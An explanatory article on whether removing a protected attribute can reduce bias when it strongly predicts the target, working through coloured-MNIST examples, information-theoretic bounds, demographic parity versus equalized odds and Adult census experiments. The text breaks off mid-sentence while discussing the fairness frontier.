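# Can removing a protected attribute reduce bias when the attribute strongly predicts the target?

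## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that a model's prediction is not supposed to depend on. Attribute bias removal is the attempt to train a model that meets this requirement. This is difficult when the attribute and the target, the thing to be predicted, nearly always go together in the training data, because a model can then score well by detecting the attribute alone. Researchers often study the problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, before they turn to data about people. They give nearly all examples of each digit the same colour, such as red for zeros and green for ones. A classifier trained on these images can identify nearly every digit by its colour without having learned anything about shape.

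In this toy problem, the digit is the target, Y, and colour stands in for the protected attribute, A. The model turns the input image, X, into a representation, Z, the internal features it uses to compute its answer. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls a training image bias-aligned if the colour rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it doesn't. So a red zero is bias-aligned and a green zero is bias-conflicting. The conflicting share, ε, is the fraction of training examples that are bias-conflicting.

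The digits are commonly coloured in one of two ways. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, gave each digit its own mean colour and drew the colour of every training image from a normal distribution around that mean, so a smaller variance makes colour a better guide to the digit. Nam and colleagues instead fixed the share of conflicting images, at values from 5% down to 0.5%. The stated share can be slightly higher than the actual one. *CosFairNet* (2024) lists 52,551 aligned and 2,449 conflicting images for its 5% setting, which is 4.5%, and its other settings are also about a tenth below their stated shares. This would be expected if 5% of the images received a random colour and one in ten of those received its digit's usual colour by chance.

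A correlation of this kind does not always bias a model. When Nam and colleagues trained a network to name the colour instead of the digit, the correlation barely hurt its performance. They argue that such a correlation causes problems only when the attribute is easier to learn than the target.

### A two-by-two example, and how to measure the bias in it

Two digits and two colours are enough for the arithmetic. Let Y and A each take the values 0 and 1, each value half the time, and let 5% of examples conflict (ε = 0.05). Out of 10,000 training examples, the counts in this running example are:

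| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Y = 1 | 250 | 4,750 |

Anyone who guesses Y from A is right 95% of the time. Most of the theory measures the same thing in terms of information.

Entropy, H(Y), is the uncertainty about Y before observing anything else. It is calculated as H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has two equally likely values, so its entropy is −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit.

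Conditional entropy, H(Y|A), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. In each column of the table the split is 95 to 5, so

H(Y|A) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Three quarters of that figure comes from the rare 5%.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y: I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) ≈ 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. It is symmetric in Y and A, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

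*Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) uses H(Y|A) to measure bias strength. A lower value means a stronger bias, and H(Y|A) = 0 is extreme bias, where the attribute determines the target and no conflicting example exists. A weakness of this measure is that H(Y|A) is also low when the target hardly varies. For a disease that affects 1% of men and 1% of women, it is 0.08 bits, though sex carries no information about the disease. The running example avoids this by keeping Y balanced, so H(Y|A) is below 1 bit only if A carries information about Y.

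Base-2 logarithms give results in bits and natural logarithms give them in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the 0.29 bits above are 0.20 nats. Li and colleagues do not state their unit, but they report H(Y|A) = 0.69 for a balanced version of the Adult census data, where the task is to predict high or low income and the attribute is sex. Since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, their figures must be in nats.

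### What "removing the attribute" can mean

"Removing a protected attribute" can refer to at least three operations: deleting the attribute's column from the data, making the representation uninformative about the attribute, and rebalancing the training examples so that the attribute and target are no longer associated. Results about one operation often don't apply to the others.

Deleting the column is the obvious move, and it fails whenever other features encode the attribute. Imagine a lender that in the past approved 80% of applicants from group 1 and 40% from group 0, regardless of anything else about them. The two groups mostly live in different districts. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on district alone, and the model approves wherever past approvals exceed half:

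| District | Applicants from group 1 | Applicants from group 0 | Approved in the past | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 76 of 100 | approve |
| South | 10 | 90 | 44 of 100 | refuse |

The model now approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. With the column, it would have approved everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Deleting the column narrowed the gap in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 80, but the gap is still twice as wide as in the lender's past decisions.

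Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed in *Discrimination-aware data mining* that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. They connected the problem to redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described redundant encodings, where the attribute can be inferred from other data. For example, deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a user is gay, because this can be inferred from the user's friendships.

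*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) compares decision trees trained with and without the sensitive column, measuring how much more often each tree gave a positive prediction to the favoured group than to the other group. On US census income data, with sex as the attribute, the difference was 16.5 percentage points with the column and 16.7 without it. On two other data sets, removing the column reduced the difference by about two points. On the 2001 Dutch census, the difference fell from 34.9 to 17.9 points, so deletion can substantially reduce bias when the remaining features encode the attribute poorly.

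Removing proxies along with the protected attribute helps less than one might hope. In the experiments of *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), a classifier could still predict gender or race after the features most correlated with them were also removed. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure this leakage by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features together and recording how well it separates the groups. Deleting the protected attribute is now called fairness through unawareness, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) repeats the warning against it.

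Images have no column for a protected attribute that one could delete. Converting pictures of coloured digits to grey removes the colour, and Kim and colleagues trained a model on grey images for comparison. No comparable filter removes a person's sex from a photograph of their face.

Much of the later work therefore operates on the representation Z. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, state the aim as minimising I(Z;A) while keeping I(Z;Y) at or above a chosen level. Exact removal means I(Z;A) = 0 on the training distribution, so no classifier can predict A from Z better than it could without Z. Kim and colleagues approximate this by training a second network to predict the colour from Z, while training the first network to produce a Z from which that prediction fails. Researchers use the term concept erasure when the later task is unknown and the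 goal is only to prevent anyone from reading the attribute from Z.

Exact removal rules out even a model that ignores colour and recognises every shape without error. For such a model, Z is a copy of Y, so I(Z;A) equals I(Y;A). In the running example this is 0.71 bits, because a digit's shape strongly predicts its colour in the training data. A model that uses only colour has an I(Z;A) of 1 bit, so a penalty on I(Z;A) is almost as large for the desired model as for the one that relies on colour.

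Rebalancing changes the data rather than the representation. Kamiran and Calders weight each example by the frequency its combination of Y and A would have if the two were independent, divided by that combination's actual frequency. In the running example, an aligned example gets 0.25/0.475 ≈ 0.53 and a conflicting one gets 0.25/0.025 = 10. The 500 conflicting examples then carry as much total weight as the other 9,500, and H(Y|A) in the weighted data returns to 1 bit. The images still contain colour, and Z may well encode it, but colour no longer helps to predict the digit. The method needs overlap, meaning that every combination of target and attribute occurs in the data, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

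### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Fairness criteria usually concern the model's prediction, Ŷ, and two recur throughout this literature. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A, which for a yes-or-no prediction means equal rates of positive predictions in every group. Equalized odds, introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same Y. Every group must then have the same true-positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model predicts to be positive) and the same false-positive rate (the share of actual negatives that it predicts to be positive).

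Meeting one criterion can mean failing another when the groups differ in how often the target is positive. This difference is called the base-rate gap. Ceccon and colleagues report that 31% of men and 11% of women in the Adult data have the higher income, a gap of 20 points. The widest gap in their collection of fairness data sets is 55 points. The running example has a larger gap of 90 points, since Y = 1 for 95% of one group and 5% of the other.

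With a base-rate gap, a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, since a prediction that matches the truth can hardly be discriminatory. Following Dwork and colleagues, they also point out that a firm could satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) measures violations by the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' positive-prediction rates. In the running example, that gap is 0.90 for the perfect predictor and only slightly larger, 1.00, for a predictor that copies A. Equalized odds distinguishes the two completely, because the perfect predictor catches every positive in both groups, while the copying predictor catches every positive in one group and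 none in the other.

A useful predictor also cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds here. Suppose equalized odds holds, so both groups have the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f. The rate of positive predictions is then 0.95t + 0.05f in one group and 0.05t + 0.95f in the other. These are equal only if t = f, in which case the prediction carries no information about Y. Exact removal guarantees demographic parity, because if Z is independent of A, so is anything computed from Z alone. Any useful predictor computed from Z alone must therefore violate equalized odds in this example.

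Equalized odds is also limited because it treats the labels as correct. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau that recorded a match as successful if the company hired the applicant. Its client companies had systematically favoured white men for senior posts. A model that predicted those records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce that preference.

### Accurate on which data?

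The accuracy of a debiased model depends heavily on the test data. If 5% of the test examples are conflicting, as in the training data, the rule that copies A is right 95% of the time. On a balanced test set, where every combination of target and attribute is equally common, the same rule is right half the time when the target and attribute each have two values, and one time in ten with ten digits and ten colours. A model that classifies by shape and errs on one image in ten, whatever the colour, scores 90% on both test sets. It is five points behind the colour rule on the biased set and, in the two-value case, forty points ahead on the balanced set.

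Either question can be the right one. A lender whose future applicants will resemble its past ones may care about accuracy on data like the training data. Someone who suspects that the correlation is an accident of how the data was collected, or who objects to any use of it, will want to know how a model performs without it. Kim and colleagues build the second situation into their definition of the problem, in which the mutual information between colour and digit is large in training and close to zero at test time. Nam and colleagues and Li and colleagues also test on balanced sets, as well as on a harsher set that keeps only the conflicting examples, where the colour rule is always wrong. So even if removing A provably reduces accuracy on the training distribution, it may raise or lower accuracy on a balanced test set.

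## Mathematical results: how much information about the target survives removal

Exact removal makes the representation Z independent of the attribute A on the training distribution. If A predicts the target Y well on that distribution, most of the information that helps to predict Y also helps to predict A, so removing it makes Y harder to predict from Z. Information theory gives an upper bound on how much information about Y can remain in Z. This bound depends only on the joint distribution of Y and A, so it applies to every training method. All figures in this section are in bits.

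### A bound that holds for every representation

Li and colleagues proved that any three random variables Z, Y and A satisfy

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

The left side is the information Z carries about the target, which limits how well any classifier using Z can perform. The right side contains the information Z still carries about the attribute and H(Y|A), which is low when the bias is strong.

A short proof starts from the pair (Y, A). Z carries at least as much information about the pair as about Y alone, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A). The chain rule for mutual information splits the larger quantity into what Z reveals about A and what Z then adds about Y for someone who already knows A:

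I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A).

The last term cannot exceed H(Y|A), because Z cannot resolve more uncertainty about Y than there was. That gives the bound.

Under extreme bias A determines Y, so H(Y|A) = 0 and the bound becomes I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A). Each bit of information about A that training removes from Z then lowers the bound by one bit, and exact removal lowers it to zero. The zero also follows without the inequality. If every zero is red and every one is green, the digit is a function of the colour, so a Z that is independent of the colour is also independent of the digit. Li and colleagues conclude that no classifier can outperform a random guess. A constant guess can still be right most of the time if one target value is much more common than the other, but using Z can't improve on it. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023), the extended version of that paper, also derives a condition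 that the data must meet for any method to escape this trade-off.

Information theorists knew the inequality before it was applied to neural networks, from studying how to release useful data (Y) without revealing a secret (A). *Secrecy by Design With Applications to Privacy and Compression* (Shkel, Blum and Poor, 2020) gave the version for exact removal, I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y|A). *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) allowed some of the secret to leak and added the permitted leakage to the right side. Li and colleagues published the same bound in 2023, and their contribution was to apply it to bias removal and test it on images and census records.

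### When the bound is loose

The proof discards two quantities on the way. Keeping them turns the inequality into an identity. The chain rule can also split I(Z;Y,A) in the other order, as I(Z;Y) + I(Z;A|Y), and I(Z;Y|A) equals H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A). Setting the two splits equal gives

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;A) + H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) − I(Z;A|Y).

The bound is loose by exactly the sum of the two subtracted terms. H(Y|Z,A) is the uncertainty about the target that remains when both Z and A are known, so it is large when Z has lost information about the target. I(Z;A|Y) is surplus attribute information, which is what Z reveals about A beyond what Y already implies. For example, a representation that distinguishes red zeros from green zeros contains surplus attribute information.

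In the running example, with two digits, two colours and 5% conflicting examples, four simple representations compare as follows:

| What Z contains | I(Z;A) | Bound on I(Z;Y) | Actual I(Z;Y) | Uncertainty left about Y, given Z and A | Surplus attribute information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Colour only | 1 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Digit only | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
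| Digit and colour | 1 | 1.29 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

A bound of 1.29 bits restricts nothing, because the digit holds only one bit. In general, the right side reaches H(Y) once I(Z;A) reaches I(Y;A), so the bound constrains only representations that carry less information about the attribute than the target does. It therefore cannot explain why an ordinary classifier that has learned colour performs poorly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the failure to training, which is likely to lead the classifier to rely on such a predictive attribute.

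Zamani and colleagues showed that the bound is attainable whenever the target determines the attribute. Suppose the digits 0 to 4 are always red, the digits 5 to 9 are always green, and all ten are equally common. The digit holds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, one of which is the colour. Let Z be the digit's position within its colour group, so that 0 and 5 share a value, 1 and 6 share the next, and so on. Each value is equally common among red and green digits, so Z is independent of colour, yet it retains 2.32 bits, which is all of H(Y|A). Removing colour loses one bit and keeps most of the information about the digit, even though colour and digit are strongly associated. If the colour determined the digit, no information about the digit would remain.

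### What a perfect predictor has to retain

Suppose Z identifies the target without error, so that I(Z;Y) = H(Y). Putting this into the bound and rearranging gives

I(Z;A) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|A) = I(Y;A).

The model that recognises every shape without error retains 0.71 bits about colour, which is therefore the least that any perfect predictor can retain. Whenever Y and A are associated at all, no model can remove all information about A and still predict Y perfectly.

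*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) states as a theorem that if Z identifies Y, then Z carries at least as much information about A as Y does. The printed proof misapplies the chain rule in one step, but the result is sound because Y is then a function of Z, and no function of Z can carry more information about A than Z does.

Penalising the surplus I(Z;A|Y) instead of I(Z;A) avoids penalising the perfect predictor, since the surplus is zero for Z = Y. It is 0.29 bits for a Z that contains only colour. When the surplus is zero, Z is independent of A among examples with the same target, which guarantees equalized odds for any prediction made from Z alone. But the surplus cannot exceed H(A|Y), the uncertainty about the attribute once the target is known. In the running example, H(A|Y) shrinks towards zero as conflicting examples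 disappear, so under very strong bias the penalty is nearly the same for a model that uses shape as for one that uses colour.

### The running example under exact removal

With I(Z;A) = 0, the bound implies that Z retains at most 0.29 of the digit's one bit of information, so H(Y|Z) is at least 0.71. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate. For a target with two values, a classifier with error rate e must satisfy h(e) ≥ H(Y|Z), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e). Since h reaches 0.71 at e ≈ 0.196, every classifier that uses only Z errs on at least about 20% of examples like the training data, compared with 5% for a classifier that copies the colour.

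Shkel and colleagues proved that when whoever designs Z has access to both Y and A, some information about Y can survive exact removal of A if and only if H(Y|A) > 0. The extreme case above shows that the condition is necessary. Sufficiency needs a proof because a ceiling above zero does not by itself guarantee that any useful information can survive.

The condition H(Y|A) > 0 is also sufficient for some Z to be independent of A and still carry information about Y. If it holds, two target values, y₀ and y₁, both occur in some group a. Let Z be a coin flip that is fair in every other group. In group a, let the probability of heads be ½ + d/p(y₀|a) when the target is y₀, ½ − d/p(y₁|a) when it is y₁, and ½ otherwise, for some small d > 0. The two adjustments cancel within group a, so heads has probability ½ in every group and Z is independent of A. But heads is more likely with y₀ than with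 y₁ in group a, so Z carries some information about Y. A model can generate Z if its input determines both the target and the attribute, as a picture of a coloured digit does.

The coin preserves very little. Shkel and colleagues describe a more efficient method, known as the functional representation lemma:

1. For each group, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each target value, with lengths equal to the shares of those values in the group.
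2. Give each example a random point within the segment for its own group and target value.
3. Let Z record which part of the interval the point falls in, cutting wherever a segment ends in any group.

The points spread evenly over the whole interval in every group, so they reveal nothing about A. Together with A, however, a point determines Y. In the running example, zeros occupy the first 95% of the interval in the group A = 0 and the first 5% in the group A = 1. Cutting at 0.05 and 0.95 gives Z three values, and the 10,000 training examples fall on average as follows:

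| Value of Z | Y = 0, A = 0 | Y = 1, A = 0 | Y = 0, A = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Middle | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| High | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Each row contains as many examples with A = 0 as with A = 1, so A is completely removed from Z. The 500 conflicting examples are all in the top and bottom rows, each matched by an aligned example of the same digit in the other colour. Z identifies the digit in those rows, but in the middle row, which holds 90% of the data, both digits are equally likely. On average, Z carries 0.10 bits of information about the digit, and a classifier that uses only Z is wrong 45% of the time.

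No representation can do better than 0.10 bits here. Zhao and colleagues proved that when Y and A each have two values and the input determines both, the most that can survive exact removal is

H(Y) − Δ · H(A),

where Δ is the base-rate gap, here 0.9. Since Z is distributed identically in both groups, it cannot account for a 90-point difference in how often Y = 1. The difference has to come from cases in which Y varies with A while Z stays the same. Those make up at least 90% of the total, and in them Z leaves Y as uncertain as A is. So the true maximum is about a third of the 0.29 bits that the general bound permits, and the 20% error rate derived from that bound is far too optimistic.

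In *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (2022), Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund derived the same 0.10 bits by a different method. They also gave the exact maximum for a two-valued target when the attribute has any finite number of values, and an upper limit for targets with more than two values. Suppose there are ten digits and ten colours, and 5% of images conflict, with their colours spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. H(Y|A) is then 0.44 bits, but by that upper limit at most 0.18 of the digit's 3.32 bits can survive exact removal. A construction like the one above reaches this limit with a Z that gives the digit in about one image in eighteen and is blank otherwise. A classifier that uses this Z is right on 15% of images, compared with 10% for guessing.

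These losses are severe because the target holds no more information than the attribute. Shkel and colleagues also proved that at least H(Y) − H(A) bits can always survive, so removing a two-valued attribute never has to lose more than one bit of information about the target. One bit may be all the information in a yes-or-no target, but it is a small part of a target with twenty bits. When the attribute has a great many values, a result in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) gives a better guarantee, which is that the amount that can survive is at most log₂(I(Y;A) + 1) + 4 bits below H(Y|A).

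How much information the three-valued Z preserves also depends on the measure. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) uses extended versions of these lemmas to design compressed representations with perfect demographic parity. One of its two objectives is I(Z;Y|A), the information Z provides about the target beyond what the attribute supplies. By that measure, the three-valued Z keeps the full 0.29 bits, because Z and A together determine the digit. The 0.10-bit figure applies when only Z is known.

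### Exact removal may require using the attribute

The three-valued Z treats red and green zeros differently, so a model must detect colour to compute it. Suppose instead that Z in the running example depends only on the digit's shape, and let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that a zero and a one receive a given value of Z. That value then occurs with probability 0.95q₀ + 0.05q₁ in the group A = 0 and 0.05q₀ + 0.95q₁ in the group A = 1, and these are equal only if q₀ = q₁. Exact removal requires this equality for every value of Z, so a model that ignores colour can achieve it only if Z carries no information about the digit.

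Shkel and colleagues cite a general condition for when a Z that depends only on the target can be useful. In a table where each row gives the probabilities of the attribute values for one target value, a useful Z exists if and only if the rows are linearly dependent. They always are when the target has more values than the attribute, which is why a model could compute the position within a colour group from shape alone. When the target and attribute have the same number of values, the rows are dependent only by coincidence. So when a yes-or-no target is associated with a two-valued attribute, a useful model cannot achieve exact removal without using the attribute.

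The results above apply to the distribution on which Z is independent of A. On a balanced test set, H(Y|A) is one bit, so a representation that contains only the digit can be independent of colour and still keep the whole bit. The three-valued Z supports 76% accuracy on the same set, up from 55% on data like the training data, but it is no longer independent of A. Half of the examples with A = 0 receive the value "high", compared with fewer than 3% of those with A = 1.

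### The information plane

Zhao and colleagues plot these trade-offs on what they call the information plane. Each representation is a point, with I(Z;Y) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;A) on the vertical axis. The feasible region is the set of points that correspond to some representation of the input. The ideal representation would be in the bottom right corner, with all the information about the target and none about the attribute, but no representation can achieve this whenever the target and the attribute are associated.

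The region is convex. Given two representations, one can choose between them at random for each example and record the choice, and the resulting information values are weighted averages of the original two. A few extreme points therefore establish that everything between them is reachable. In the running example they are:

| Representation | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;A) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Most target information under exact removal | 0.10 | 0 |
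| Target only | 1 | 0.71 |
| Whole input | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute only | 0.71 | 1 |
| Most attribute information when Z is independent of the target | 0 | 0.10 |

For classification, Zhao and colleagues call the polygon an inner bound, because representations outside it might also exist. The inequality of Li and colleagues gives an outer bound, shown on the map as a straight line from 0.29 bits on the horizontal axis up to the "target only" point, where it meets the polygon. The best possible trade-off lies between that line and the polygon's edge. For example, some representation with 0.36 bits about colour retains 0.55 bits about the digit, and none can retain more than 0.65.

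The 2022 analysis already contains much of the 2023 bound. It gives the same minimum leakage for a perfect predictor and a stronger limit for exact removal, though its proof covers only a binary target and attribute. The 2023 inequality covers any number of values and every level of leakage between exact removal and perfect prediction, as the privacy bound of Zamani and colleagues already did.

Zhao and colleagues also compared trained models with their theoretical limits, using the Adult census data with income as the target and sex as the attribute. By their formulas, exact removal of sex could preserve 0.63 of the roughly 0.80 bits of information about income, and a perfect predictor would need to retain only 0.04 bits about sex. An ordinary neural network's representation held 0.22 bits about income and 0.09 about sex. Adversarial training to hide sex reduced these to 0.20 and 0.07. They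 conclude that both representations are suboptimal, but the formulas assume that the input determines income exactly. Census records do not, so the models may have less room for improvement than the formulas suggest. The limit for exact removal is still far above what either network learned, so it does not explain their performance at this moderate bias strength.

For numerical targets Zhao and colleagues could say more, measuring information by the share of variance that Z explains. If ρ is the correlation between Y and A, and Z may explain a share α of the attribute's variance (with α no greater than ρ²), their limit on the share of the target's variance that Z can explain simplifies to

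(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α)².

When the underlying features follow a normal distribution, some representation reaches this limit. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between digit and colour in the running example, a Z that explains none of the attribute's variance can explain up to 19% of the target's. Letting Z explain 1% of the attribute's variance raises that to 27%, and 5% raises it to 39%. In this setting, the share of the target's variance that Z can explain falls fastest as the last traces of the attribute are removed.

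## Mathematical results: how many errors equal prediction rates cost

Bits of information measure the loss from removal only indirectly, because people who use a classifier mostly care how often it is wrong. A simpler argument bounds the errors directly. Exact removal guarantees demographic parity, meaning that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. If the target is positive more often in one group than in the other, that single rate cannot match the true rate in both, so the classifier must make errors in at least one group.

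For a target and an attribute with two values each, Zhao and Gordon proved that every predictor satisfying demographic parity has

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ,

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the groups A = 0 and A = 1, and Δ is the base-rate gap.

To prove this, let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates, and let r be the rate of positive predictions, which is the same in both groups. Each false positive raises a group's number of positive predictions by one relative to its number of actual positives, and each false negative lowers it by one. So r − b₀ is the share of false positives in the group A = 0 minus the share of false negatives. Err₀ is the sum of the same two shares, so it is at least |r − b₀|. Likewise, Err₁ is at least |r − b₁|. Adding the two gives

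Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |r − b₀| + |r − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁| = Δ,

because going from b₀ to b₁ by way of r is never shorter than going directly.

The proof doesn't refer to Z, so the bound covers every predictor with equal prediction rates, including those that take A as an input and those whose outputs are adjusted after training. The bound also implies that at least one group has an error rate of Δ/2 or more. In 2022, Zhao and Gordon extended the result to attributes with more than two values. The bound then has no closed-form expression, but a linear program can compute it by finding the single distribution of predictions that is closest overall to the groups' target distributions.

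### The ceiling of ½ + ε

In the running example the base rates are 95% and 5%, so the two groups' error rates sum to at least 90%. Because the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is half that sum. It is therefore at least 45%, and accuracy is at most 55%.

For any conflicting share ε below one half, the base rates are 1 − ε and ε, and the gap is 1 − 2ε. A predictor with equal prediction rates therefore has an overall error rate of at least ½ − ε and an accuracy of at most ½ + ε. A constant guess already achieves ½, so such a predictor can improve on guessing by at most ε. This limit applies to data with the same correlation as the training data, not to balanced data.

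Some predictor reaches the ceiling if it can tell both the digit and the colour. Pick any rate r between 5% and 95%. In the group A = 0, predict 1 for every actual one, and then for randomly chosen zeros until the rate reaches r. In the group A = 1, predict 1 only for actual ones, chosen at random until the rate reaches r. With 5,000 examples in each group, the errors are:

| Rate of positive predictions | Errors in group A = 0 | Errors in group A = 1 | Overall error rate |
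|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4,500 | 45% |
| 50% | 2,250 | 2,250 | 45% |
| 95% | 4,500 | 0 | 45% |

Changing r moves errors from one group to the other without changing the total. A predictor can satisfy demographic parity while getting everyone in one group right and 90% of the other group wrong. In all three rows, the 4,500 errors are all on aligned examples, so the predictor gets every conflicting example right.

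The random choice is necessary here. A deterministic rule that uses only the digit and the colour has four cases to decide, and every such rule with equal prediction rates is right exactly half the time. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) works out when randomised fair classifiers are more accurate than deterministic ones. In a real image, an irrelevant detail such as the slant of a stroke could replace the coin flip.

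With ten equally common digits and ten colours, the same kind of counting gives a ceiling of 1/10 + ε. With 5% conflicting images, the ceiling is 15%, which matches the ten-digit construction in the previous section.

When the groups differ in size, the minimum overall error rate is Δ multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. A predictor reaches this minimum by matching r to the larger group's base rate. All the extra errors then fall on the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon state their bound as an unweighted sum because the overall error rate can stay low even when a small group's error rate is high.

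### Why the entropy ceiling is looser

The entropy bound limits I(Z;Y) to H(Y|A) under exact removal, and Fano's inequality turns that limit into a ceiling on accuracy. The two ceilings differ widely:

| Conflicting share | Accuracy of copying the colour | Ceiling from entropy | Ceiling from counting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| 5% | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| 1% | 99% | 67% | 51% |
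| 0.5% | 99.5% | 62% | 50.5% |

Part of the difference arises because the entropy bound is loose. At 5% conflicting examples, the bound is 0.29 bits, but the true maximum is 0.10. Using 0.10 bits in Fano's inequality lowers the ceiling from 80% to 68%.

The remaining 13 points arise because Fano's inequality allows for the most favourable spread of information over the examples. When a predictor is close to guessing, a little information spread evenly improves accuracy a lot, and 0.10 bits would be enough for a 68% chance of being right on each example. Exact removal rules out this even spread. The three-valued Z from the previous section, for example, has all its information in 10% of the examples, so its accuracy is only 55%.

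### When removal is only approximate

Training rarely achieves exact parity. If the groups' positive-prediction rates differ by a parity gap g, the route from b₀ to b₁ passes through two rates instead of one, and the bound becomes

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ − g.

In the running example, allowing a parity gap of 0.30 reduces the lower bound on the average error from 45% to 30%. The bound reaches zero at a gap of 0.90, the gap of the perfect predictor.

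Zhao and Gordon also prove a version of this bound for the representation Z. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the groups in how often any event defined by Z occurs. No predictor computed from Z can have a parity gap larger than TV, so the sum of the errors is at least Δ − TV. When the groups are equally large, the best possible classifier of A from Z is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. So if no classifier could identify the colour from Z more than 60% of the time, TV would be at most 0.20, and the average error on the digit would be at least 35%. However, adversarial training uses only one network of limited capacity to look for the colour, and a better classifier might find it even when that network cannot.

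Leaking even a little information about A noticeably reduces the minimum error. In the running example, letting I(Z;A) be 0.01 bits instead of zero permits a parity gap of up to 0.12, which reduces the lower bound on the average error from 45% to 39%. The best predictor at that gap achieves this bound.

### Adversarial training on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on the Adult census data, with 30,162 records for training and 15,060 for testing. The base rates for high income are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so Δ is 0.197. They first trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers and then trained it adversarially to keep a second network, attached to its last hidden layer, from predicting sex. A coefficient ρ set the strength of the adversarial penalty. The last column of the table is 0.197 minus the remaining parity gap.

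| Penalty ρ | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Parity gap | Floor on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Errors rise as the parity gap falls, as Zhao and Gordon expected. But the ordinary network's summed error of 0.275 is already above 0.197, the minimum for exact parity. The results are consistent with the theorem but are only a weak test of it, since most of the errors occur because census records do not fully determine income.

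Raising ρ to 5 removed five sixths of the parity gap and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. Going from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only 0.004 and added 3.5 points. The theorem does not explain this increase, because its floor on the summed error rose by 0.004 while the summed error itself rose by 0.065. The stronger penalty may have removed information about sex that the predictions had not been using, which would not affect the parity gap because the gap depends only on the predictions. The penalty may also have disrupted training. For comparison, a model that predicted a low income for everybody would have no parity gap and an error rate of about 25%.

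The error rate rose from about 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women, based on the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them. Zhao and Gordon had also proved that removing the attribute should bring the groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. In the experiment, the difference fell only from 0.115 without the penalty to 0.112 with the strongest one, which they attribute to noise and to differences between the groups' best decision rules.

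### The best achievable trade-off

The Zhao–Gordon bound uses only the base rates, so it reveals little about data like Adult, where even the best predictor makes many errors. The best achievable trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible error rate for each permitted parity gap, is more informative. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) call this curve the "fairness frontier" and derive the form of the classifiers on it.

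Let η(x) be the probability that an example with input x is positive, and α(x) the probability that it belongs to the group A = 1. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier predicts positive when η(x) exceeds ½. On the frontier for demographic parity, it predicts positive when

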